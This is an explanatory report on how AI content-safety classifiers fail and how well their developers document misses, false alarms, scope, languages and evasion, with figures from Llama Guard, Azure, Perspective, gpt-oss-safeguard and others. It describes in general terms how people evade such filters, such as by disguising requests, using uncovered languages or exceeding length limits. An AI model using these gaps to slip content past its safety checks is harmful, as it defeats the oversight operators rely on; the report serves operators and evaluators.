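# Reporting the known limitations and evasions of AI content-safety classifiers

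## What safety classifiers do and what a limitation report is for

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail model or content filter, is a model that labels what people send to an AI system, or what the system answers, as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. News sites used such classifiers to screen readers' comments before they were used with chatbots. All of them let some harmful content through and block some harmless content, and people who want harmful content look for ways to evade them. A limitation report is the part of a classifier's documentation that describes where, how often and under what conditions it fails. Its main reader is the operator, the organisation that runs the classifier in its own product and must decide what other safeguards to add.

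### From input to decision

A safety classifier takes a piece of text, an image or a recording and usually outputs a score. The network described in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) ends in a function that maps its result to a number between 0 and 1. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that is given the written policy together with the conversation and trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe"; the probability of that first word serves as the score (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial filter, returns a severity level of 0, 2, 4 or 6 for each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm (Microsoft, *Transparency Note*).

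A product acts when a classifier's score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. It may delete the item, hold it for a moderator, attach a warning or reroute the request. For example, when a biology classifier fires on a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to a weaker model, Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Classifiers can check the main model's input, its output, or both. Inan and colleagues treat these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it, so the same policy needs different wording for each. Some operators check more than the user's prompt and the final answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes checks on everything the model reads, including files and web search results. It also describes blocks that can cut an answer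 off midway. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrail models, scores them on the prompt, the main model's written-out reasoning and the final answer.

The main model can also refuse a request itself, and Anthropic distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks in its developer documentation. An evaluator who counts every harmful request that fails as a classifier block will credit the classifier with the main model's refusals.

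### Four outcomes and two rates

Any item either breaks the policy or does not, and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass. Microsoft illustrates the four combinations with two mild sentences, under a policy that forbids insults:

| Outcome | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag (true positive) | "you are an idiot" | Severity 2: the filter stops an insult |
| Miss (false negative) | "you are an idiot" | Severity 0: the insult goes through |
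| False alarm (false positive) | "you are a good person" | Severity 4: the filter stops a compliment |
| Correct pass (true negative) | "you are a good person" | Severity 0: the compliment goes through |

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by all the policy-breaking items in the test. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by all the permitted items. If a classifier misses 20 of 200 insults and flags 20 of 1,000 harmless messages, its miss rate is 10 percent and its false alarm rate is 2 percent. An operator can't work out from these rates alone what share of its flags will be wrong, because that also depends on how much of its traffic breaks the policy.

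A single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error a classifier makes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate speech, Google's service and Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, had almost the same accuracy, at 62.7 and 61.6 percent. Google's service missed 35.5 percent of the hateful items and flagged 39.1 percent of the harmless ones, while Perspective missed 75.4 percent and flagged 1.2 percent. A children's forum and a newspaper's comment desk would weigh these errors very differently, so neither could choose between the two services from accuracy alone.

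Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) presents a classifier for malicious speech and tests it at several thresholds on one test set. At the default threshold of 0.20, the classifier missed 2.00 percent of malicious clips and raised false alarms on 0.15 percent of harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.70 eliminated the false alarms but increased the miss rate to 5.56 percent. Lowering it to 0.10 reduced the miss rate to 1.55 percent but tripled the false alarms.

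Developers have several ways to pick the default threshold, and each involves a judgement about how much misses and false alarms matter. One of the two methods in *Beyond Red-Teaming* maximises the Youden index, which is the share of harmful items caught plus the share of harmless items passed, minus one. This gives a percentage point of the miss rate the same weight as a percentage point of the false alarm rate, which doesn't suit an operator who considers a miss far worse. The other method sets the threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful item received. This guarantees a miss rate of zero on those items but doesn't show whether the classifier will catch new ones.

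### Three kinds of limitation

Classifiers fail for different reasons, and an operator who knows only the overall miss rate cannot tell which remedy to reach for.

Safety classifiers sometimes miss harmful content that nobody has tried to disguise. The 2025 audit compared Civil Comments, a set of longer and mostly explicit comments, with the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where hostility is usually expressed through stereotype and implication. The auditors did not disguise the text for this comparison, but all five services missed more in the second set because the hostility was harder to recognise. Amazon's miss rate rose from 8.1 to 25.1 percent and Perspective's from 20.9 to 55 percent.

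Misses like these occur at a roughly steady rate as long as the traffic stays the same, so an operator can measure them on its own data and plan for them. Microsoft advises customers to check the item against the category definitions first, since some apparent misses are disagreements about the policy. It then suggests trying a different severity threshold or adding a blocklist of terms. If neither works, the customer can build a custom category or send the case to Microsoft.

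An evasion is a deliberate way of presenting forbidden content so that the classifier misses it. Anthropic describes, in general terms, people who disguise a dangerous biology task as ordinary research. The measured miss rate is a poor guide to evasion because it averages over items collected beforehand, whereas a person trying to get through chooses the item, watches what happens and tries again. That person, or anyone they tell, may also be able to repeat a success.

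A stricter threshold may help against evasion, but the operator also needs safeguards that do not fail together with the classifier and a way to discourage repeated attempts. Anthropic does a little of both. It reroutes flagged requests to a weaker model, which limits what a person can gain by trying again after a block. It also charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any answer appears, including biology requests, and says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks. Honest users also pay when the classifier is wrong, and Anthropic says it applies the charge in the categories where its false alarm rates are lowest.

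Content can also fall outside the classifier's scope because it involves harms, languages, media or lengths that the developer never built the classifier to handle. Perspective has no category for self-harm, which Inan and colleagues cite as one reason the categories of different tools are hard to line up. A calmly worded message encouraging self-harm may well get a low toxicity score, and that score could be correct by the classifier's own definition of toxicity. Changing the threshold won't fix this, so the operator needs another classifier for that harm or has to keep such traffic out of the product.

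Classifiers are commonly limited by language. Microsoft trained and tested its text filter for four harm categories on eight languages, and warns that accuracy may vary in others. This warning is useful because it tells an operator with Polish or Hindi users to run its own test before relying on the filter. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that Jigsaw left out of the published documentation. An operator who didn't know this would have assumed a low score covered the whole text, and would have had no reason to split long comments into pieces.

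A limitation can belong to more than one of these kinds. A gap in scope becomes an evasion once someone deliberately uses it, and a report that lists it only as a gap in scope will understate the risk.

### Who writes, and what the operator decides

The developer, the organisation that builds the classifier, writes most of the documentation. It knows the training data and the labelling rules and usually chose the default threshold. What it lacks is knowledge of each customer's traffic, and Microsoft accordingly offers no general accuracy figure for its filter; it tells customers to test on their own data, perhaps starting with 50 items per category. (Fifty is enough to find gross problems and far too few to pin down a miss rate of one or two percent.)

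An evaluator is a person or body other than the developer that tests the classifier. Evaluators have less stake in a good result than the developer does, but they often see only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The 2025 audit, for example, measured how often identity words such as "gay" and "muslim" contributed to false alarms, but it was done without access to the training data that might explain why.

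The operator reads what both have written and decides whether to adopt the classifier and, if so, at what threshold. In Microsoft's example, a game for children would block from a lower severity level than the default, and a game for adults might block from a higher one. To choose sensibly, the operator needs both error rates at several settings, which developers do not always supply. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would include many harmless ones. When it narrowed the biology classifier in August 2026, it reported that biology-related reroutings had fallen by about 85 percent in its own testing. It was less exact about misses, writing that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, so readers learn very little about how the change affected them.

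The report also helps operators decide which other safeguards to add and when to involve a person. Hartmann and colleagues describe three broad arrangements for operators of moderation services: a moderator decides with the score as a guide, a moderator reviews only items near the threshold, or the software acts alone. Jigsaw advised against letting Perspective act alone.

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* recommends sending clips with borderline scores, for example between 0.4 and 0.6, to human review. At the default threshold of 0.20, the classifier has already flagged every clip in that band, so reviewers would correct false alarms but never see a miss. An operator worried about misses would have to send them clips scoring just below 0.20 instead, and can work that out only if the documentation gives the threshold.

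### The model card proposal

This information usually goes in a model card, a short public document on a model's intended use, performance and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format. It noted that electronic components come with datasheets on how they perform under different test conditions, while machine learning had no equivalent. Users often discovered a model's systematic errors only after it was in use and had harmed someone. The proposed card is one or two pages long and covers intended and out-of-scope uses, the decision threshold and the reason for it, and test results broken down by group.

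The paper gives two worked examples, a detector of smiles in photographs and Perspective's TOXICITY classifier. For TOXICITY, Mitchell and colleagues listed supporting human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments as intended uses, and ruled out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals. They examined frequently attacked groups, using words for sexual orientation, gender identity and race. The testers inserted each identity word into the same template sentences, some toxic and some not. Real comments would have been a poor test because so many that mention these groups are abusive. Version 1 of the classifier performed badly on several words, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". After Jigsaw worked on the problem, version 5 performed much more evenly across the words.

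The card acknowledged that its test data covered only a small set of very specific comments. It was less useful for setting a threshold because it reported pinned AUC, which measures performance across all possible thresholds. Pinned AUC captures how well the scores separate toxic from non-toxic comments when comments about a group are mixed with a background of other comments. The smile detector's card gave miss and false alarm rates at a stated threshold. The toxicity classifier's card gave neither, though those rates mattered more to an operator there, and it had no entry for deliberate evasion.

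The improvement in version 5 did not end the problem. In the 2024 tests behind *Lost in Moderation*, "gay" was again among the words that contributed most to Perspective's false alarms on one of the datasets. Jigsaw kept publishing model cards and advice on thresholds, which Hartmann and colleagues call uncommon openness for a commercial service, but it also retrained the model without version numbers or a change log. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the test on the original card. Mitchell and colleagues had warned that a card's accuracy depends on its writers' integrity, and they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

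## What developers publish now and what the law requires

Developers now usually document a model with a model card, and nearly every popular open model has one. Far fewer cards contain anything that would help an operator predict failures. Two surveys of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, quantify this. Both cover AI models in general and don't report separately on safety classifiers.

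### Two surveys of model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 had a model card, though these accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which standard sections each card contained. About three quarters of the cards described the model's training, but only 17.4 percent had a section on limitations. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, the figure was 39 percent.

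A limitations section may not describe any limitations. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by topic and found disclaimers in 89.2 percent of the filled-in sections among the top 100 cards. That figure comes from fewer than 40 cards, and the share among all filled-in sections on the site was 11.6 percent. A typical disclaimer warns that the model is "not intended for production", which gives an operator nothing to do except avoid the model. Limits of the model itself appeared in 27.2 percent of all filled-in sections. Some of these are useful. For example, an operator who reads that a model accepts at most 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) knows to split longer texts.

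Hugging Face's own user research had found the limitations section of a model card among the hardest to write, though the writing itself takes little time. One of the survey's researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, averaging 40 minutes each, and weekly downloads of those models rose moderately compared with similar models left alone. A good card for a safety classifier would take much longer, because someone has to measure the error rates first.

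That survey's data are now four years old. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) with the most downloads as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2 percent had what the paper calls safety-specific fields. The researchers searched the cards for keywords based on risk categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so a passing mention of a risk could count. Liang and colleagues applied a stricter test by looking for a section on limitations, so the increase from 39 to 75 percent is not a measure of progress.

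Chae and colleagues make the more serious complaint that the cards' safety sections often say a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer tested it, which failures turned up, or what kinds of attack make it less safe. They don't count how many cards do this, and theirs is a position paper that proposes its own template, so the complaint is best read as an informed judgement. They did measure whether popular models have fuller documentation. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many governance terms a card used, so an operator can't assume that a widely used model is well documented. The developer's identity mattered more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen.

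### What three classifier developers disclose

An operator comparing classifiers would want to know how much harmful content each one misses, by type of harm, language and threshold, which evasions the developer knows about, and what data the developer used for testing. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each publish some of this information, but they omit different parts.

Microsoft's Transparency Note for Azure AI Content Safety, in its November 2024 text, warns that the filter might miss harmful content in languages it was not trained on, in unclear or edited images, or in newly coined language. The filter might also misjudge words whose meaning depends on context, and high volumes may delay detection. Microsoft gives no rates for these failures and does not list deliberate evasion, unless edited images count. The note is more useful on text length. The service accepts at most 1,000 characters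 of text per call and is more accurate on shorter texts, though Microsoft does not say by how much.

Microsoft's *Principles and approach* still listed a transparency document for the service in September 2026. Newer technical pages, from June 2026, give no error rates either, and one of them describes the severity thresholds the wrong way round. It calls "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive, but the filter flags everything from low severity upwards at "Low" and only the most severe content at "High". An operator who chose "High" to be strict would let low- and medium-severity content through.

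Meta publishes error rates, but the miss rate takes some work to find. *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the card for a classifier that covers 14 categories of harm in eight languages, gives false alarm rates and F1 scores in its main tables. F1 combines recall, the share of policy-breaking items the classifier catches, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The miss rate is 100 percent minus recall, which appears only in a table near the end that compares the normal model with a compressed version. From that table, the normal model's miss rate on AI answers works out to 6.9 percent in English and 19.5 percent in the multilingual test. On users' prompts, the rates were 5.7 and 10.1 percent.

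The card breaks results down by language only as F1 and false alarm rates, and a reader cannot work out the miss rate from those two numbers alone. The missing piece is the share of test items that break the policy. If that share is *p*, and *F* is the false alarm rate, then

recall = F1 × (1 + *F* × (1 − *p*) / *p*) / (2 − F1).

For Thai, the card gives an F1 of 0.834 and a false alarm rate of 3.0 percent. If half the Thai test items broke the policy, the classifier missed about 26 percent of them. If only a tenth did, it missed about 9 percent. The difference would matter a great deal to an operator with Thai users, and Meta could have shown which figure is right by adding one column to the table.

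Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the card for the 2025 successor, includes recall in its main results table. When checking the main model's answers, the classifier, which also handles images, missed 31 percent of harmful content in English and an average of 57 percent across seven other languages. It missed 59 percent when the prompt included a single image and 39 percent when it included several. False alarm rates ranged from 3 to 11 percent. Meta deserves some credit for publishing such surprisingly poor results, but the card gives no equivalent rates for users' prompts.

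Each figure for English and for images is an equally weighted average over 13 categories of harm. Meta must have had a separate result for each category to calculate these averages, but the card does not include those results. With an average miss rate of 31 percent, the classifier could catch nearly all content about indiscriminate weapons and miss most defamation, or the reverse. The card does include two warnings that can help operators identify uses that need further testing. Judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims can require current facts, and Meta recommends more complex systems for operators who are especially sensitive to those harms. Meta also says that most image tests used only a few images, typically three.

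Meta's only warning about evasion in the card is that the classifier "may be susceptible to adversarial attacks or prompt injection attacks". Prompt injection means planting text in the input to redirect a model. The Llama Guard 3 card has almost the same sentence. The warning applies to every classifier built on a language model, and Meta doesn't report in either card which classes of attack it tried or how often they worked. The newer card does refer readers to a separate Meta model for detecting such attacks.

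Some limits appear only outside the model card. Meta's usage guide, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, says that Llama Guard 4 does not support AI-generated images and is not designed to judge an image without text. It also says that any text submitted with an image should be in English. The card mentions none of these limits, so an operator could read the whole card and still deploy the classifier on AI-generated images.

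**OpenAI.** gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reason through a written policy supplied by the operator before labelling a text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3 percent for the larger model and 43.6 percent for the smaller one. The testers gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under every policy.

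The model's accuracy on each policy is higher than its score of 46.3 percent suggests, but the score is hard to interpret. If errors under different policies were independent and equally common, the score would mean about 77 percent accuracy on each policy with three policies per item, or about 93 percent with ten. OpenAI doesn't state the number of policies or divide the errors into misses and false alarms, so the score is useful mainly for comparing models on the same test. OpenAI's larger general model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 43.2 percent, and an internal classifier called Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 percent.

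OpenAI also reports that the larger model has F1 scores of 82.9 percent on OpenAI's own 2022 moderation dataset and 79.3 percent on ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot. Both datasets and the models are public, so an operator can run the classifier on the datasets and count the misses. OpenAI based its policy prompts on internal policies, so the operator would have to write its own, and the results could differ from the published ones.

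Only two of the document's ten tables measure classification. The others test the models as chatbots. OpenAI advises against this use but tested it because anyone can use an open-weight model that way. OpenAI says this clearly, but the tables are still easy to misread. One gives scores on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, ranging from 60.2 percent in Yoruba to 85.3 percent in Spanish for the larger model at its highest reasoning setting. An operator has reason to suspect from these scores that the classifier will be weaker in Yoruba, but can't tell from them how much harmful Yoruba text it would miss.

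The evasion tests have the same problem. They measure whether someone chatting with the model can trick it into producing harmful content. OpenAI argues that resisting such tricks matters less for a classifier, because end users will not be talking to it. But they will often write the text it labels, and some will disguise that text to get it through. The document contains no test of how often the model mislabels disguised text.

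OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives. OpenAI reduces the cost of running its own Safety Reasoner partly by using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to send to it. The larger model never receives the content that the smaller classifiers miss, so an operator who copies this arrangement should measure the smaller classifiers' miss rate too. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include invented content or language that does not reflect the operator's policy, so a moderator reviewing a decision should not rely on it to explain how the policy applies.

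| Question | Azure AI Content Safety | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | None | 6.9% on English answers, 19.5% on multilingual answers | 31% English, 57% other languages, 59% one image, 39% several images | None; accuracy and F1 only |
| Results by type of harm | None | F1 and false alarm rate for code interpreter abuse only | Averages only | None |
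| Threshold | Adjustable severity levels, without error rates | Adjustable score; test setting not stated | Not stated | No score threshold; reasoning setting for the classification tests not stated |
| Languages | Eight named, without error rates | F1 and false alarm rate for seven besides English | One average over seven besides English | No classification results by language |
| Evasions | None, apart from edited images | One general warning | One general warning and a pointer to another model | Tested only in chat use |
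| Test data | None described; customers told to use their own | Internal set | Internal set | Internal set and two public sets |

### The argument against a single figure

Microsoft says it publishes no rates because customers use the filter in so many ways that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy". This is a fair point, and Meta's two cards illustrate it.

The differences reported in the Llama Guard 4 card imply that Llama Guard 3's recall on English answers was about 65 percent, a miss rate of roughly 35 percent. Llama Guard 3's own card gives a miss rate of 6.9 percent for what appears to be the same task. In the multilingual tests, the miss rate is about 55 percent based on the newer card and 19.5 percent based on the older one. Meta does not explain the gap. The newer test may contain harder items, and giving every category equal weight may raise the influence of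 categories that the classifier handles badly. An operator who had planned around the 6.9 percent figure would have faced about five times as many misses as expected on English content resembling the newer test.

A single universal figure would therefore mislead people, but a developer can still usefully publish a miss rate measured on a described set of items at a stated threshold. This gives operators something to compare with their own traffic. Rates from two different tests would be better, because the difference between them shows how much the result depends on the test. *Lost in Moderation* reported rates of this kind for five commercial services without any inside access. Microsoft presumably has results for each of the eight languages in which it tested its text filter, and could publish them with a warning about how well they apply outside those tests.

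Meta left competitors out of the Llama Guard 4 card for a related reason. Rival classifiers follow different policies, so a test built around Meta's policy would be unfair to them. This is a good argument against a general ranking, but it matters less to an operator, who has one policy to enforce and wants to know which classifier enforces it best. If a classifier's built-in policy allows something the operator forbids, the operator will count every such item as a miss, however closely the classifier follows its own policy.

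### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

EU law does require error rates, but from online services. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires providers of intermediary services, which carry or store content for their users, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. For automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless their service counts as very large.

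Article 42 adds requirements for very large platforms and search engines, which the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must report at least every six months and break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. The law therefore requires a more detailed breakdown by language from a large platform than Microsoft or OpenAI publishes for its classifier.

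The phrase "possible rate of error" allows quite different calculations. If a platform's software removes 10,000 posts and the platform restores 200 after complaints, it could report an error rate of 2 percent. That rate covers only posts the software flagged, and counts only the mistakes that someone successfully contested. It would be the same whether the software had missed 5,000 forbidden posts or 50,000. To estimate misses, people have to check a sample of the posts the software allowed. Readers therefore can't use a published error rate to judge misses unless the platform explains how it calculated the rate.

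The early reports were hard to compare for other reasons too. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes inconsistent data, a lack of detail and no standard structure across platforms. The European Commission responded with common templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), and platforms published the first harmonised, machine-readable reports in February 2026, according to the Commission.

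Platforms that use the same reporting template may still publish numbers that aren't comparable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first systematic check of data quality under the new rules. It covers the eight largest social media platforms in the EU and concludes, as its title indicates, that their reporting is poorly harmonized. An operator should be cautious about using one platform's published accuracy as a benchmark for its own classifier, or ranking platforms by it.

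The published figures may also be inaccurate. Zornetta (2026) recounts that transparency reports have long been seen as public relations, partly because outsiders could not verify them. For that reason, she considers the independent audits that Article 37 requires of very large platforms one of the act's most significant innovations. An audit could establish how a platform calculated its error rate and whether the underlying sample supports it. The act does not require these audits of smaller services, so readers of their reports have to rely on what the services choose to explain.

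### Instructions for use under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating what developers tell operators. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to give instructions for use to the organisations that will run it. These must state the accuracy users can expect and how the provider measured it. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy, robustness or security, and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. This article would require much of what the classifier documents lack, including some account of deliberate attack. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this year's amendments marked in the text of the act.

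Those amendments have delayed the duty. High-risk requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. The amendment does not change the Digital Services Act, so platforms' reporting duties continue.

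Article 13's narrow scope limits its effect on classifier documentation more than its delay does. The article covers only high-risk systems. Annex III, the act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, includes areas such as recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement, but not ordinary content moderation. A filter that screens comments or chatbot conversations will therefore usually fall outside Article 13, even after December 2027.

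Disclosure rules for the most powerful models are unlikely to make developers report the limitations of their safety classifiers. Chae and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act require safety disclosures mainly for models trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, respectively. Few safety classifiers are likely to come near either threshold.

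### Classifiers sold as components

Most operators buy a classifier as a service or download one and connect it to their product, rather than building their own. Microsoft connects its own products in a similar way. The guardrails in its Foundry platform use classification models from Azure AI Content Safety to check prompts and answers, and can also check an AI agent's exchanges with its tools.

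The Digital Services Act places the reporting duty on the service that moderates content. A social network that uses Llama Guard must report on the accuracy of its automated moderation, but Article 15 does not require Meta, as the developer, to tell the network the classifier's miss rate. Meta does have to report on Facebook and Instagram, which it runs. A vendor such as Microsoft may also run hosting services that fall under the act, but its customers' moderation does not count as its own.

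The AI Act places a duty on component suppliers in one situation, when their component is built into a high-risk system. If a company builds a classifier into a recruitment tool that interviews applicants by chat, for example, Article 25 requires the classifier's supplier and the tool's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to obtain the classifier's error rates. The article exempts suppliers that offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under such a licence, Apache 2.0, but trained it from general-purpose models, so it isn't obvious whether the exemption applies.

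Neither law requires the developer of a classifier in an ordinary chat product or comment section to publish a miss rate or give one to the customer. The operator can ask for the figures before signing a contract and can also measure them itself. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes an online tool in which customers can load their own data and monitor recall, but the operator first needs people who can label the data correctly.

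## Stating what the classifier does not cover

A miss rate applies only to the kind of content the developer tested. A classifier that catches 95 percent of written threats in English will catch none in voice messages if the operator's product never sends it the audio. Gaps like this are hard to notice because content outside a classifier's scope usually produces no flag, so the operator's dashboard looks the same as it would if the harm never happened.

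The developer can prevent this by stating which harms, languages and media the classifier covers, how much text and how many conversation turns it reads, what context it receives, and which routes through the product it checks. For each of these, the developer should state what is excluded as well as what is included.

### Harm categories and the policy behind them

Developers usually state the harms a classifier covers as a list of category names, so readers have to guess much of what each category includes. The sample instruction in NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety*, the 2025 model card for a text classifier, lists 23 categories, including "Immoral/Unethical" and "Other". A university that wants to stop students buying essays can't tell from these names whether the classifier would flag an offer to write one. A usable entry gives the rule behind the category name, an example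 that fits the rule and a similar one that doesn't, and any related harms that the category leaves out.

Operators can check the entry by sending the classifier a few clear violations of each rule in their own policy. If it flags none of the violations of a rule, that harm is probably out of scope. NVIDIA lets operators add categories to its classifier's instruction, which might bring the missing harm into scope. NVIDIA tested the classifier on public datasets with unfamiliar categories, but those tests can't show how well it would handle a category an operator has just invented.

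*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI content moderators, gives some evidence of how classifiers perform outside their documented scope. The four specialised guardrail models tested raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose language models, but could miss more harmful content outside that scope. An operator therefore shouldn't take a lack of flags as a sign that a classifier covers a harm.

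A product built around a classifier can narrow the scope further. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs AI Gateway, a service that passes requests between an operator's application and AI models. Its Guardrails feature checks those requests with Meta's Llama Guard 3, but uses only 13 of the classifier's 14 categories. It leaves out code interpreter abuse, which an operator who had read only Meta's model card would expect it to cover.

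### The published scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers

Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to general use in July 2026, after a suspension, and then published a detailed scope list for the classifiers that detect cybersecurity misuse, along with a draft scale for rating the severity of bypasses. Many of the requests are dual use, meaning that they can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

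| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; writing or debugging malware; phishing that delivers malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system); writing code that exploits a vulnerability | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
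| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; analysing logs; reverse engineering malware | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

It also lists topics outside these classifiers' scope, including fraud and scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, solving captchas, web scraping, and general financial crime.

The classifiers block some low-risk and benign requests because of what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which means blocking even requests that are probably harmless unless they look very clearly safe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a wider margin means fewer misses and more false alarms, and that the company made the margin much wider for this model than for any earlier one. An improved classifier added before the relaunch also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

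Operators can use this list to make decisions. A penetration-testing firm should expect Fable 5 to be unavailable for its main work and choose another model. A software company can use Fable 5 for debugging but has to accept that a weaker model will sometimes answer instead. An email provider can see that these classifiers cover phishing that delivers malware but not scam letters without malware.

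But the email provider can't tell whether it needs its own fraud classifier. Anthropic writes that separate classifiers block some of the out-of-scope topics and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which are which. It also gives no miss rates, false alarm rates or languages. "A large fraction" of low-risk requests could be 30 percent or 80 percent, and a security team would plan very differently for each. If Anthropic published a measured block rate for each of the four categories, the team would know the actual figure, and evaluators wouldn't have to argue over whether a deliberate block in the safety margin counts as a false alarm.

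Anthropic aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other companies' widely available models can't easily find, so the boundary will move as those models improve. An operator usually can't know in advance whether those models could easily find a vulnerability that hasn't been discovered yet.

The list describes how Anthropic intends the classifiers to behave, which the company warns may change. Operators can check the benign and low-risk entries by sending a sample of their own routine requests and counting how many are blocked. They should also note the date of the scope they relied on. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its separate biology classifier in August 2026, it opened Fable 5 to more clinical questions but continued to reroute virology, toxicology and molecular design. The change would have given a clinic that rejected the model at launch a reason to reconsider it, but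 not a drug developer.

### Languages

"Supports Hindi" can mean that a classifier accepts Hindi text, that the developer trained it on Hindi, or that someone has measured how much harmful Hindi it misses. Operators can learn what to expect only from the measurement. *CREST* (2025) presents a guardrail model for 100 languages that its developers trained on 13, relying on similarities between languages to cover the rest. In its model card, NVIDIA describes the language model underneath its classifier as multilingual, but says that multilingual support for the classifier comes with version 3. A hurried reader could easily mistake the first statement for a claim about the classifier.

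Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems on hate speech in eleven languages. The harmful items were about 140 statements per language that demean a group without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless items looked similar, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Native-speaking experts had written or validated the items in every language except English.

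The table shows results for two guardrail models. Qwen3Guard-8B's developers report coverage of 119 languages. PolyGuard's developers trained it on 17 languages, including all 11 in the test.

| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: hateful items missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless items flagged | PolyGuard: hateful items missed | PolyGuard: harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
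| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Dutch | 10.0% | 25.1% | 2.1% | 58.9% |
| Italian | 11.4% | 26.1% | 1.4% | 59.1% |
| French | 12.1% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 63.0% |
| Portuguese | 12.3% | 25.6% | 3.6% | 63.6% |
| German | 15.9% | 31.0% | 5.5% | 65.4% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 2.9% | 63.9% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

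Qwen3Guard missed about nine times as much in Hindi as in English, and the gap between its best and worst languages was 68.5 points. Chance alone would produce some gap in samples this small. But when Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10 percent, the average gap was only 9.2 points with 100 items per language and 6.5 points with 200.

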